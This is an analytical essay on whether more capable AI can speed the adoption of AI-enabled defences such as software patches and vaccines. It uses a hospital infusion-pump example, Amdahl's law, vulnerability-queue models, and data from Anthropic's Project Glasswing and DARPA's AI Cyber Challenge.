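# Can Advanced AI Remove the Barriers to Adopting AI-Enabled Defences?

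## The dispute over whether better AI speeds its own adoption

An AI-enabled defence is a protective measure that an AI system has helped to find, make or run, such as a correction to a faulty program or a vaccine against a new virus. For example, an AI system might examine the software in a hospital's infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins, and find a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, in this case to change a dose. Someone at the pump manufacturer must check that the flaw is real. Programmers then write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and test that it breaks nothing else. If the flaw is in a freely shared component, that component's maintainer, often a volunteer, must decide whether to accept the change. The released patch is called an upstream fix, but the hospital's pumps still run the old software. Patients are not safer until the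 hospital's technical staff install the patch, which requires them to learn of the release, get approval to alter equipment in clinical use, and find an hour when no patient is attached to the pump.

An adoption bottleneck is a step that limits how fast or how widely a working defence protects people. At any time, the bottlenecks set an adoption cap, which is the most protection the defence can give, however good it is. If a third of hospitals have installed a perfect patch, it protects only that third. Capability means what an AI system can do once somebody has given it a task, access and permission. In this example, the hospitals control the access and permission.

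The gap matters to the debate over how fast AI should develop. Opponents of slowing it down point to the defences that a slowdown would cost. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one form of this argument, that if developers make their models useless for finding bugs in critical software, defenders lose the tool while determined attackers train their own. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that calls their general view of AI deeply wrong, agrees with them here and warns against slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up offensive ones. Others answer that organisations take up defences so slowly that faster AI progress would protect few additional people. Some reply that sufficiently capable AI would clear the bottlenecks to adoption too, which is the claim in dispute.

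### Three versions of the claim

People who make this claim may mean any of three things.

1. *Shortening*: more capable AI makes particular steps faster, such as writing the patch or filling in the approval form.
2. *Removal*: more capable AI lifts the adoption cap altogether, so that protection arrives about as fast as AI can produce it.
3. *Winning the race*: more capable AI lifts the cap soon enough to matter against attackers who have similar AI.

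Evidence that AI shortens steps in adoption does little to show that it removes the barriers or that defenders will win the race against attackers. If a tool writes a patch in an hour instead of a week, a hospital is still exposed until its pumps are free to be patched. Defenders can win the race without removing the barriers, since a defender who needs three weeks is still in time if the attacker needs four. Removing the barriers would not guarantee a win either, because if that takes ten years, it will come too late for the flaws that attackers find this year.

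### Amodei's argument that intelligence works around its limits

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the most developed argument for the optimistic side. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI models, and he assumes a system far more capable than those of 2024. It surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. To work out what such a system still could not speed up, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a task may likewise gain little from more intelligence once something else is scarce.

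He lists five things that may be scarce or fixed. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at a certain rate and people take time to reply. The second is data, which may be missing. Third, some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Fourth, human constraints, such as clinical trial law and people's habits, rule out many faster routes. Fifth, physical laws cannot be broken.

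Amodei's important point for adoption is that limits that are rigid in the short run may soften later, because AI can look for ways around them. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what would otherwise take months of animal experiments. If clinical trials are slow, it might help reform the trial system or improve the science until trials are cheaper or less necessary. Over time, Amodei writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors, even if they never fully dissolve".

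The last half of that sentence stops short of claiming that the barriers can be removed. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be avoided. That may be right, but it is an argument about who carries the burden of proof, and it doesn't show how to avoid them.

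Amodei is most confident about discovery. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, but doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments have to build on each other. He is also fairly hopeful about clinical trials. He argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the effect, and that better drugs would pass faster. By his count, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough.

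He is more guarded about getting treatments to people. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, given a huge effort by governments and charities. His most useful suggestion is to pick defences that require less of the people they protect. A malaria vaccine that people need only once is easier to distribute than a treatment they need for every infection, and releasing altered mosquitoes would take a few central actions instead of millions of individual ones. More capable AI can raise an adoption cap this way, by providing defences that are easier to adopt rather than by making people adopt them faster.

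### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the history of earlier technologies that AI will take decades to spread through society. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a decision by a person or firm to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of adoption through society). In their view, invention can advance quickly while the later stages remain slow, because those stages have their own limits on speed.

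Safety is one of these limits. Where mistakes can injure people, regulators and organisations delay new systems for testing, and testing can still miss a great deal. The company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly repeated diagnoses doctors had already made.

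Organisations also take time to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed in the productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Staff also carry much of an organisation's knowledge in their heads, and an AI system cannot learn it from documents. Trial and error is also harder outside a simulation. A game-playing program can improve by playing against itself for a few hours, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and error because developers could safely expand each round of road testing only so much.

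Narayanan and Kapoor flatly deny that advanced AI can remove the barriers to adoption. They say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

The proposed speed limits on adoption mostly concern organisations that adopt AI itself, with its unpredictable errors. A hospital that installs a patch is adopting ordinary software, even if an AI wrote it, and does not have to reorganise around it as factories did around electricity. The precedent of electrification therefore probably overstates the delay for a routine patch. It fits much better where the defence is itself an AI system with access to the hospital's network, or where the hospital has to replace a legacy system (old equipment or software that is hard to change or no longer receives updates).

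Advanced AI also differs from the dynamo in that it might be able to draw up the plans for a better factory. But according to Narayanan and Kapoor, factory owners learned what worked through experiments across many industries. Even with faster planning, adopters would still have to wait for the results of such experiments.

### How the positions have moved

Dwarkesh Patel put something close to the removal claim to Amodei in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model cannot do the job. He said firms hire people all the time, even though a new employee is far more trouble than an AI system that can read the company's files in minutes and share what it learns with its copies. The idea of the drop-in worker is based on the same reasoning. This is an AI agent that could take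 over a remote employee's job, using the same tools and accounts, without the employer having to reorganise.

Amodei disagreed. He said any developer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, yet large enterprises adopt such products many months after start-ups do. Lawyers have to review the purchase, the tool has to pass security and compliance checks, and executives have to justify the cost to the managers below them. He described adoption as fast but "not infinitely fast". He thought it could take one or two years, or at a stretch five, to get from the arrival of the AI he imagines to trillions of dollars in revenue. He also recalled that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after the vaccine. Amodei has a commercial interest in this explanation, since a seller may prefer to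 blame slow customers rather than the product, as Patel suspected. His example is still telling, because these enterprises want the product and are buying it.

Competition might also overcome slow adoption. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities on the point that a technology's ability to improve itself does not mean it will be adopted. The post accepts this but asks whether new firms that use AI well could displace slower ones. They could in some industries, but a rival that patches faster seldom displaces a hospital or water utility, and these are among the organisations whose protection matters most.

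Narayanan and Kapoor reaffirm their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that even if AI improved itself, a long causal chain would separate its capabilities from their effects. They also argue that many limits on AI systems are outside those systems, and should be. On this view, some of the delay is a safeguard, and an AI system that got around it would remove a protection as well as a bottleneck.

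In their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and they put publicly available models at most a few months behind the best ones. They do not see the defenders' position as hopeless, because automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human can match, and defenders, who had the same tools and better access to their own systems, turned them to their advantage after a painful period.

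A lead of a few months is short compared with how long many defenders go between patches. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a 2024 survey by TXOne Networks of organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% applied patches monthly or more often, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. The figures are rough because the survey had 150 respondents, but they would have to be badly wrong for a few months to be ample time.

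The two camps now disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both accept that factors outside the AI system limit adoption, and even *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first. They disagree about whether more capable AI will overcome those limits within years or whether they will last for decades, and the answer may differ from one limit to another.

### Four kinds of step

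The table sorts the steps by what sets their pace, for a software patch and for a medical countermeasure (a vaccine, drug or test used against a biological threat).

| What sets the pace | Software patch | Medical countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled work | Programmers find the flaw, then write and test the patch | Scientists design a vaccine and write up the trial data |
| Permission | A maintainer accepts the change; a hospital approves it | A regulator authorises the vaccine |
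| Physical or biological time | Equipment has to stop during installation | Trial volunteers need time to develop immunity |
| Willingness | Managers accept the cost and the disruption | People agree to take the vaccine |

The claim that better AI speeds its own adoption is most plausible where skilled work is in short supply, because more capable AI can do more of that work. In the TXOne survey, 48% of respondents named limited staff or expertise as a main barrier to patching, and AI could plausibly relieve much of that shortage. But 47% named worries about downtime. More expertise might shorten a stoppage or schedule it better, but the machine still has to stop and somebody has to accept the loss.

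Better AI can speed up only part of the process of getting permission. It can help prepare an application, but a person or body with the authority to decide must still do so, and an AI system does not gain that authority by being right. A hospital could let an AI system install patches without asking each time, but people at the hospital would have to choose to allow that. Greater intelligence does little to shorten physical and biological processes directly, although a cleverer defence can sometimes avoid the wait, as in Amodei's examples.

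Better AI could make people more or less willing to adopt it. Amodei observes that individuals usually adopt health and consumer technologies eventually, despite their objections, and that the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. If more capable systems also cause more alarming incidents, AI progress could speed up the skilled work while making people slower to consent to adoption.

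Defences against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, fit this scheme less well. The few companies that build advanced models are the main adopters of training methods and monitoring tools for those models, so these defences can cover much of the danger without thousands of separate decisions to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely mainly on hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, which face the same bottlenecks as the patch for the hospital's pumps. On either view, the evidence about wide adoption has to come mostly from cybersecurity, and secondarily from medicine.

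## How much time is saved when AI speeds up only some steps

If each step towards a patched pump starts only when the one before it ends, the total delay is the sum of the steps, and speeding up one step saves only the days that step used to take. Computer engineers know the consequence as Amdahl's law, which they apply to programs in which many processors can share some of the work but not all of it. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by this factor:

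gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the part that takes as long as before, and p/s is the time still needed for the part that AI speeds up. However large s becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If AI speeds up half of a process, the whole process can run at most twice as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same bound to people working with AI agents. The agents replace the processors, and human thinking about unfamiliar problems is the part that stays slow.

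### A worked example

The table uses invented figures, in days, for a single flaw in the hospital's pumps.

| Step | No AI | AI speeds up the first four steps | Agents also do the hands-on installation | Hospital also cuts the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing the patch | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installation: hands-on work | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
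| Installation: waiting and approval | 35 | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| **Total** | **104** | **47** | **39** | **9** |
| **Gain** | | **2.2 times** | **2.7 times** | **11.6 times** |

In the second column of figures, AI cuts 61 days of work to four, making it about 15 times faster, but the hospital is protected only 2.2 times sooner. The speed-up varies by step, from seven times for release to 30 times for discovery. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general formula for such cases, which divides each step's share of the original time by that step's speed-up, adds the results and takes the inverse. Here it also gives 2.2.

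Better models would add little further speedup. If the first four steps took no time at all, the 43 days of installation would remain, and the whole process would be 2.4 times faster. If agents also did the hands-on work, the process would be at most about three times faster, because the 35 days of waiting and approval are a third of the original total.

Cutting the hospital's waiting time from 35 days to five saves 30 days with or without AI, but that saving is a larger share of the total once AI has shortened the other steps. Without AI, the total would fall from 104 days to 74, making the process 1.4 times as fast. With AI doing the other work, it would fall from 39 days to nine, making the process more than four times as fast. AI progress therefore gives organisations a stronger reason to shorten their approvals, even if AI doesn't shorten them itself.

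Advertised speed-ups often apply to only one stage of a process. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reported that AI made one early stage of design up to 50 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) warns that such figures do not measure how much sooner a chip is delivered. It proposes measuring the time until a responsible reviewer can accept a change. For a patch, the equivalent is the time until the pump is running it.

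### When flaws arrive faster than people can fix them

The formula covers a single flaw, but defenders have to deal with many at once, using the same staff. A backlog grows whenever flaws arrive faster than defenders fix them. If 100 arrive each week and a team fixes 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week. Suppose AI then triples the arrivals and doubles the fixes. Now 300 arrive each week and the team fixes 120, so the backlog grows by 180 a week, more than four times as fast as before, even though the team is twice as productive. To keep up, the team would have to fix 300 flaws a week, five times its original rate.

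A backlog also delays the fix for each flaw in it. If a team fixes 60 flaws a week in order of arrival, a flaw with 600 others ahead of it waits ten weeks before anyone starts on it. Faster discovery can therefore make a later step slower, which Amdahl's law does not account for. Wang describes the same effect in chip design, where an agent can produce more candidate designs than engineers and their testing tools can examine, so the number of accepted changes may fall.

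Open-source maintainers have already had this problem. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations use an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to disclose flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. According to the security company VulnCheck, maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the findings five months into the project.

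More sensitive detection can have a similar effect inside a firm. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, studied the security tickets of a large logistics company. The weekly level had settled near 100, apart from occasional spikes, but climbed towards 500 in 2025. They attribute the rise to new detection software that generated more alerts.

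*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models how a whole organisation is affected when AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. In the model, each computer system contains undiscovered flaws, and new code and configuration mistakes keep adding more. Once discovered, flaws join a backlog that staff clear at a limited rate. If reports arrive faster than staff can sort them, serious flaws start to wait behind trivial ones. An unpatched system is also easier to break into from a neighbouring system that an attacker already controls.

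The equations show that AI can't triple arrivals forever, because it runs down the stock of old flaws. The weekly example above leaves out this good news for defenders. Over the long run, discoveries can only match the rate at which new flaws enter the software, minus those that developers remove without anyone reporting them, for instance by retiring an old program. In this model, faster discovery causes a surge that eventually passes. But the surge may be long, and AI may also add to the supply of flaws by helping people write more software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that this overstates the productivity gain. If flaws increase with the amount of code, arrivals will settle at a higher level than before.

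Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with discovery running at one to ten times its normal speed. As discovery accelerated, the backlog grew and attackers compromised more systems, sooner. Faghani then compared doubling the rate of fixing with segmentation, which weakens the connections between systems so that an intruder cannot easily move from one to the next. This comparison used eight times the normal discovery speed and a network where a few hubs connect most of the systems.

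Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can limit the spread of an attack better than faster fixing in such networks, but the paper's results show the opposite. On a risk score that weights each compromised system by its importance, doubling the rate of fixing left a risk of 0.66, segmentation left 0.83, and the two together left 0.62. Faghani used synthetic data and presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, not as a measurement of real risk. The simulation also assumes that automation doubles the speed of the entire fixing process, including testing and deployment. Whether AI can do that is in dispute, so the simulation can show only how much such a speedup would help.

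### The race between installation and exploitation

A patch protects a hospital only if staff install it before an attacker uses the flaw it fixes. Faghani defines the period of exposure as the time defenders need to fix a flaw minus the time attackers need to develop a reliable way to exploit it. If the defenders finish first, the exposure is zero. Defenders who become faster can still be exposed for longer if attackers cut their own time by more.

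In the invented example, the hospital finishes installing the patch 43 days after it comes out. If attackers need 40 days to study the patch and develop an exploit, the hospital is exposed for three days. Now suppose agents take over the eight days of hands-on work, cutting installation to 35 days, while AI cuts the attackers' work to four days. The hospital is then exposed for 31 days instead of three, even though it installs the patch sooner.

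Attackers may need far less than four days. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report of an attack on recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write and test exploits, broke into a first real system in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Whether a hospital took 43 days or 35 would make no difference against an attack that fast.

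*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi et al., 2026) models the race between defenders and attackers as a queue, where each flaw stays until defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. In one illustration, five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders have the capacity to patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. When AI quadruples the speed of arrivals, patching and attacks, the backlog stays the same size but exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time. When only the attackers have AI, exploits rise to 13.23.

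Exploits rise fourfold because Yun and colleagues assume that AI quadruples the supply of flaws. Attackers exploit 41% of arriving flaws whether both sides use AI or neither does, so defenders are no more likely to lose the race over any particular flaw. The 2.5 patches and 2.06 exploits do not account for all five arriving flaws, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

In a run of the same model with 100 arrivals per unit of time, defenders who could patch exactly 100 suffered 6.79 exploits, while those who could patch 200 suffered 0.29. This suggests that if AI can raise patching capacity well above the arrival rate, exploits could fall by a much larger factor than capacity rises.

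### Equal gains for both sides

Cosandal and colleagues go further and let the number of attackers grow while a flaw remains open. They call their model a queue of branching processes. In a branching process, each member of a population can produce more members, as in an epidemic. Defenders discover each flaw after a random time, and the flaw then waits in a queue to be patched. Meanwhile attackers arrive, and each active attacker draws in others, exploits the flaw once and leaves. The model gives the average number of exploits per flaw before defenders finish patching it.

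That average stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The chance that a flaw is still open shrinks steadily over time, while the number of attackers targeting any open flaw grows. If the number of attackers grows faster than the chance shrinks, a few flaws that stay open for an unusually long time attract so many exploits that the average becomes infinite, even though most flaws may attract few or none.

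Cosandal and colleagues then double both sides' capabilities.

| Rate | Before AI | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No upper limit |

Before AI, patching is the tighter limit, but it is just fast enough to keep up with attackers. With AI, patching is much faster than it needs to be, but discovery has become too slow. Equal improvements do not preserve security, and the limit moves from patching to discovery.

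The rates change by different amounts because the model doubles some quantities and leaves others unchanged. Attackers recruit each other twice as fast but do not leave any sooner, so their net growth more than triples. Patching doubles while flaws appear no faster, so spare patching capacity rises sixfold. Discovery only doubles because nothing is subtracted from it. If AI doubled every rate in the model, the average would stay at 34 exploits per flaw, and everything would happen in half the time. The result therefore shows that equal gains can undermine security, but does not establish whether they will.

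The model's assumptions that attackers never run out of systems to attack and never lose interest are pessimistic for defenders. In an alternative version, each attacker draws in fewer newcomers as time passes, and the average remains finite. But the assumption that very long patching delays are rare is optimistic. Vulnerabilities with long delays cause most of the damage when attackers keep multiplying, and Yun and colleagues found in records of more than 4,000 open-source vulnerabilities that such delays are much more common than this kind of model implies.

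The model also has no separate step for installation, since a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as defenders finish patching it. That suits an online service whose owner fixes it centrally. For the hospital's pumps, installation would be another rate that has to keep ahead of the attackers, and it could easily be the slowest. Discovery could become the limit in organisations that already install patches quickly, while the Glasswing findings show other defenders held back by patching. Cosandal and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed total of effort, defenders do best when their discovery rate equals their spare patching capacity, so the next improvement should go to whichever is lower.

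### Steps that overlap, disappear or change

All of these calculations assume a fixed list of steps. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) says that the law assumes a fixed division between the parts of the work, and argues that the law's assumptions no longer suit modern computers. Organisations can also change how their work is divided. That gives those who expect the adoption cap to lift their best reply, which is Amodei's point that AI can look for ways around a limit.

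Running steps in parallel saves less time as AI speeds up the technical work, because there is less work left to do during the waiting. Suppose the hospital starts arranging approval and a maintenance slot as soon as someone finds the flaw, while programmers are still checking it and writing the patch. Without AI, this shortens the example from 104 days to 73, because 31 days of other work fit inside the 35 days of waiting. Once AI has reduced that other work to three days, the same overlap saves only three days, shortening the total from 39 to 36.

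Defenders can also use AI to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts this idea, known in computing as Gustafson's law, with Amdahl's law. If a hospital pump has to stop for an hour each quarter, staff may be able to use AI to install 20 patches in that hour instead of two. That would help with the growing backlog without adding downtime, but it would not help in the race against attackers, because each flaw would remain unpatched until the end of the quarter.

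Skipping a step saves more time than speeding it up. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to let developers catch flaws before they release software, so that nobody has to install a patch for them. This helps only with new products, not with pumps already on the ward. For those, Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login. A hospital still has to adopt these measures, but each one can give some protection against many flaws, including ones nobody has found yet.

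Checking can also take less time without becoming careless. Wang proposes that engineers record what each test result depends on, so that after a change they repeat only the tests it could have affected. Wang accepts that some changes will require rerunning nearly every test. Even a small edit can have wide effects, and if the record of dependencies is incomplete, engineers could rely on results that no longer hold.

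Defenders may gain a lot just by scheduling their work better. Yun and colleagues trained a program to decide when to spend more or less effort on patching. In a simulation based on the open-source records, it cut the average number of open vulnerabilities by more than 90% compared with existing practice, on the same total budget. The simulation assumes that managers can move effort around at a modest cost, and the records end when a project fixes its code, before any user installs the fix. Still, the result suggests that some of the delay comes from how organisations use their staff, which AI could help improve.

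As AI wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company then had an AI reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It suggests that organisations may get better at spotting and fixing their bottlenecks, but also says that learning the effects of taking a drug for decades would still take decades, however intelligent the AI.

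Anthropic could change its review process quickly because it owns the code and employs the reviewers. The hospital does not control the pump's software, and it cannot tell the manufacturer or a volunteer maintainer how to work. An AI system might design a nine-day process for all of them, but the 35 days of waiting would remain until each agreed to its part.

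## Finding flaws and writing the fixes

AI now finds flaws in open-source software much faster than people fix them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview and the company's other models had found in such software, and 629 upstream fixes (Anthropic, 2026). For each suspected vulnerability, somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, report it, write and test a patch, get the maintainer to accept it and release it. AI can do much of the technical work in these steps, but people still do most of the checking and make nearly all the decisions.

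### Confirming and reporting a flaw

Reproducing a flaw means making the program fail as described in the finding. Mythos Preview already attempts this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model reads a program's code, picks out places where it might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. Memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it, are the easiest to confirm because they often make the program crash. A missing permission check doesn't cause a crash, so confirming it requires knowing who the program was supposed to let in.

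Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms rather than relying on the model's own tests. The firms reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%). But they use a generous definition that counts any real bug, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

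Maintainers can be stricter. Writing for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checks Anthropic's records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and reports that Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was a bug that didn't affect security, and one was a vulnerability. Five findings in one project are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but somebody at curl still had to investigate all five.

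The model is worse at judging severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Human reviewers had found a similar gap by May, agreeing with the model's high or critical rating for 62% of the flaws they assessed. People use these ratings to decide what to fix first, so if the model marks nearly everything as urgent, maintainers have to sort the reports again. This may be one of the easier problems to solve. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used a generic prompt and that a specialist could write a better one.

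Many confirmed flaws then wait for someone to report them. Of the 6,009, only 1,862 had reached maintainers by November, and Anthropic attributes much of the delay to limited capacity. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Anthropic takes care over the other reports because maintainers already receive many poor AI-generated ones. But the delay wasted some of the checking. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

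### Writing and testing a patch

The main controlled test of AI patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' autonomous systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task.

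These totals pool all seven systems, so they probably overstate what a manufacturer would get from one of them. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws. All 11 were for programs written in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, but manufacturers use C for much of the software in devices like the hospital's pumps. The systems are now more than a year old, though, and today's models can probably do better.

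An algorithm scored the final, so no maintainer had to accept the teams' work. DARPA then offered the teams $1.4 million to work on important software in real use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. They first had to adapt their systems, partly to produce reports that maintainers could read instead of just data for a scoring algorithm. The most successful work with infrastructure was on medical devices, where the security firm Trail of Bits worked with the US health department, healthcare providers and their suppliers. Uptake elsewhere was slow. A researcher at Theori, another finalist, said that some interested organisations could not get the necessary permissions, and called red tape the biggest limitation so far.

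Google has added patch-writing to OSS-Fuzz, a service that open-source projects already use. OSS-Fuzz feeds unusual inputs to a program until it crashes, which exposes bugs with almost no false alarms. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced in July that Google had connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender looks for the cause of the crash and writes a patch. The pipeline then tests whether the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. For now, Google engineers also review every patch before it goes to a maintainer. The pipeline covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, where a crash gives the agent a clear test of success.

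Google DeepMind (2025) reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Kilian and Ingram give no newer total. Neither source gives the number of patches that maintainers rejected, so CodeMender's acceptance rate is unknown.

### Whether maintainers accept AI-written patches

Outside contributors usually offer a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge into the project or close. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,130 merged or closed security-related pull requests from AI agents. Maintainers had merged 695 of them, or 61.5%. They merged 53.9% of requests that fixed a vulnerability, a lower share than for new security features or updates to components. Across all the security requests, the share merged ranged from 49.6% for GitHub's Copilot to 86.6%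 for OpenAI's Codex, but the agents worked on different kinds of project and took on different tasks, so these figures don't rank them by skill.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower merge rate, 52.4% of 675 requests, but that total includes requests that were still open. Without those, the rate is 61.8%, almost the same as in the larger study. This agreement adds little confidence, because both studies drew on the same collection of pull requests. The collection ends in the third quarter of 2025, so it can't show how maintainers respond to agents built on 2026 models.

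Rabbi and colleagues found that maintainers often closed requests because the discussion had gone quiet or the agent had supplied no tests, so better code alone would not have saved all the rejected patches. AI can write the missing tests, but it can't give a maintainer more time to reply. An automated scanner also detected at least one new weakness in 15.4% of the requests, and maintainers merged many of those requests. A scanner's warning does not prove that attackers could use the weakness, but it is a real concern that an agent may add one weakness while fixing another.

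Whether maintainers accept a patch also depends on who offers it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 cases where agents tried to speed up slow software, which is a different task from fixing security flaws. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on. The rate rose from about a third to 70% as the agent's track record in the project improved, but it was no higher for fixes that came with tests. In the security studies, by contrast, maintainers rejected patches for missing tests, so they may want different evidence for different kinds of change. If trust comes mainly from experience with an agent, a more capable agent may still have to earn it in each project.

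A merged patch may still be faulty. Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged fixes and found that 18 worked as claimed. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs its tests did not cover. In an infusion pump, such a change could be as dangerous as the original flaw. Maintainers therefore have good reason to read a patch even after it passes every test.

### The queue in open-source projects

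Anthropic's counts show how these steps combine. In these counts, "reported" means that Anthropic had told the maintainers about a flaw, not that it had made the flaw public. Coopersmith (2026) explained this to other open-source developers in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, when he passed on the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
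| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received 3,491 new reports and released 532 patches, so more than six reports arrived for every fix. By November they had acknowledged 3,635 reports, or 71%, so they already knew about most of the unpatched flaws.

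The 12% understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. Anthropic normally gives them 90 days before it publishes the details, and many of the reports were less than 90 days old. Some maintainers release a fix without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Some reports will never need a patch because they are false alarms, duplicate other reports, or describe bugs that an attacker cannot reach. Five months into the project, Garrity counted 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

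The counts also have problems. VulnCheck's finding that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the flaws came from Anthropic's detailed ledger, which then marked 202 as fixed. The dashboard showed 421 at the time, or 1.6%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Both shares are tiny, but most of the candidate flaws in the denominator had never reached a maintainer.

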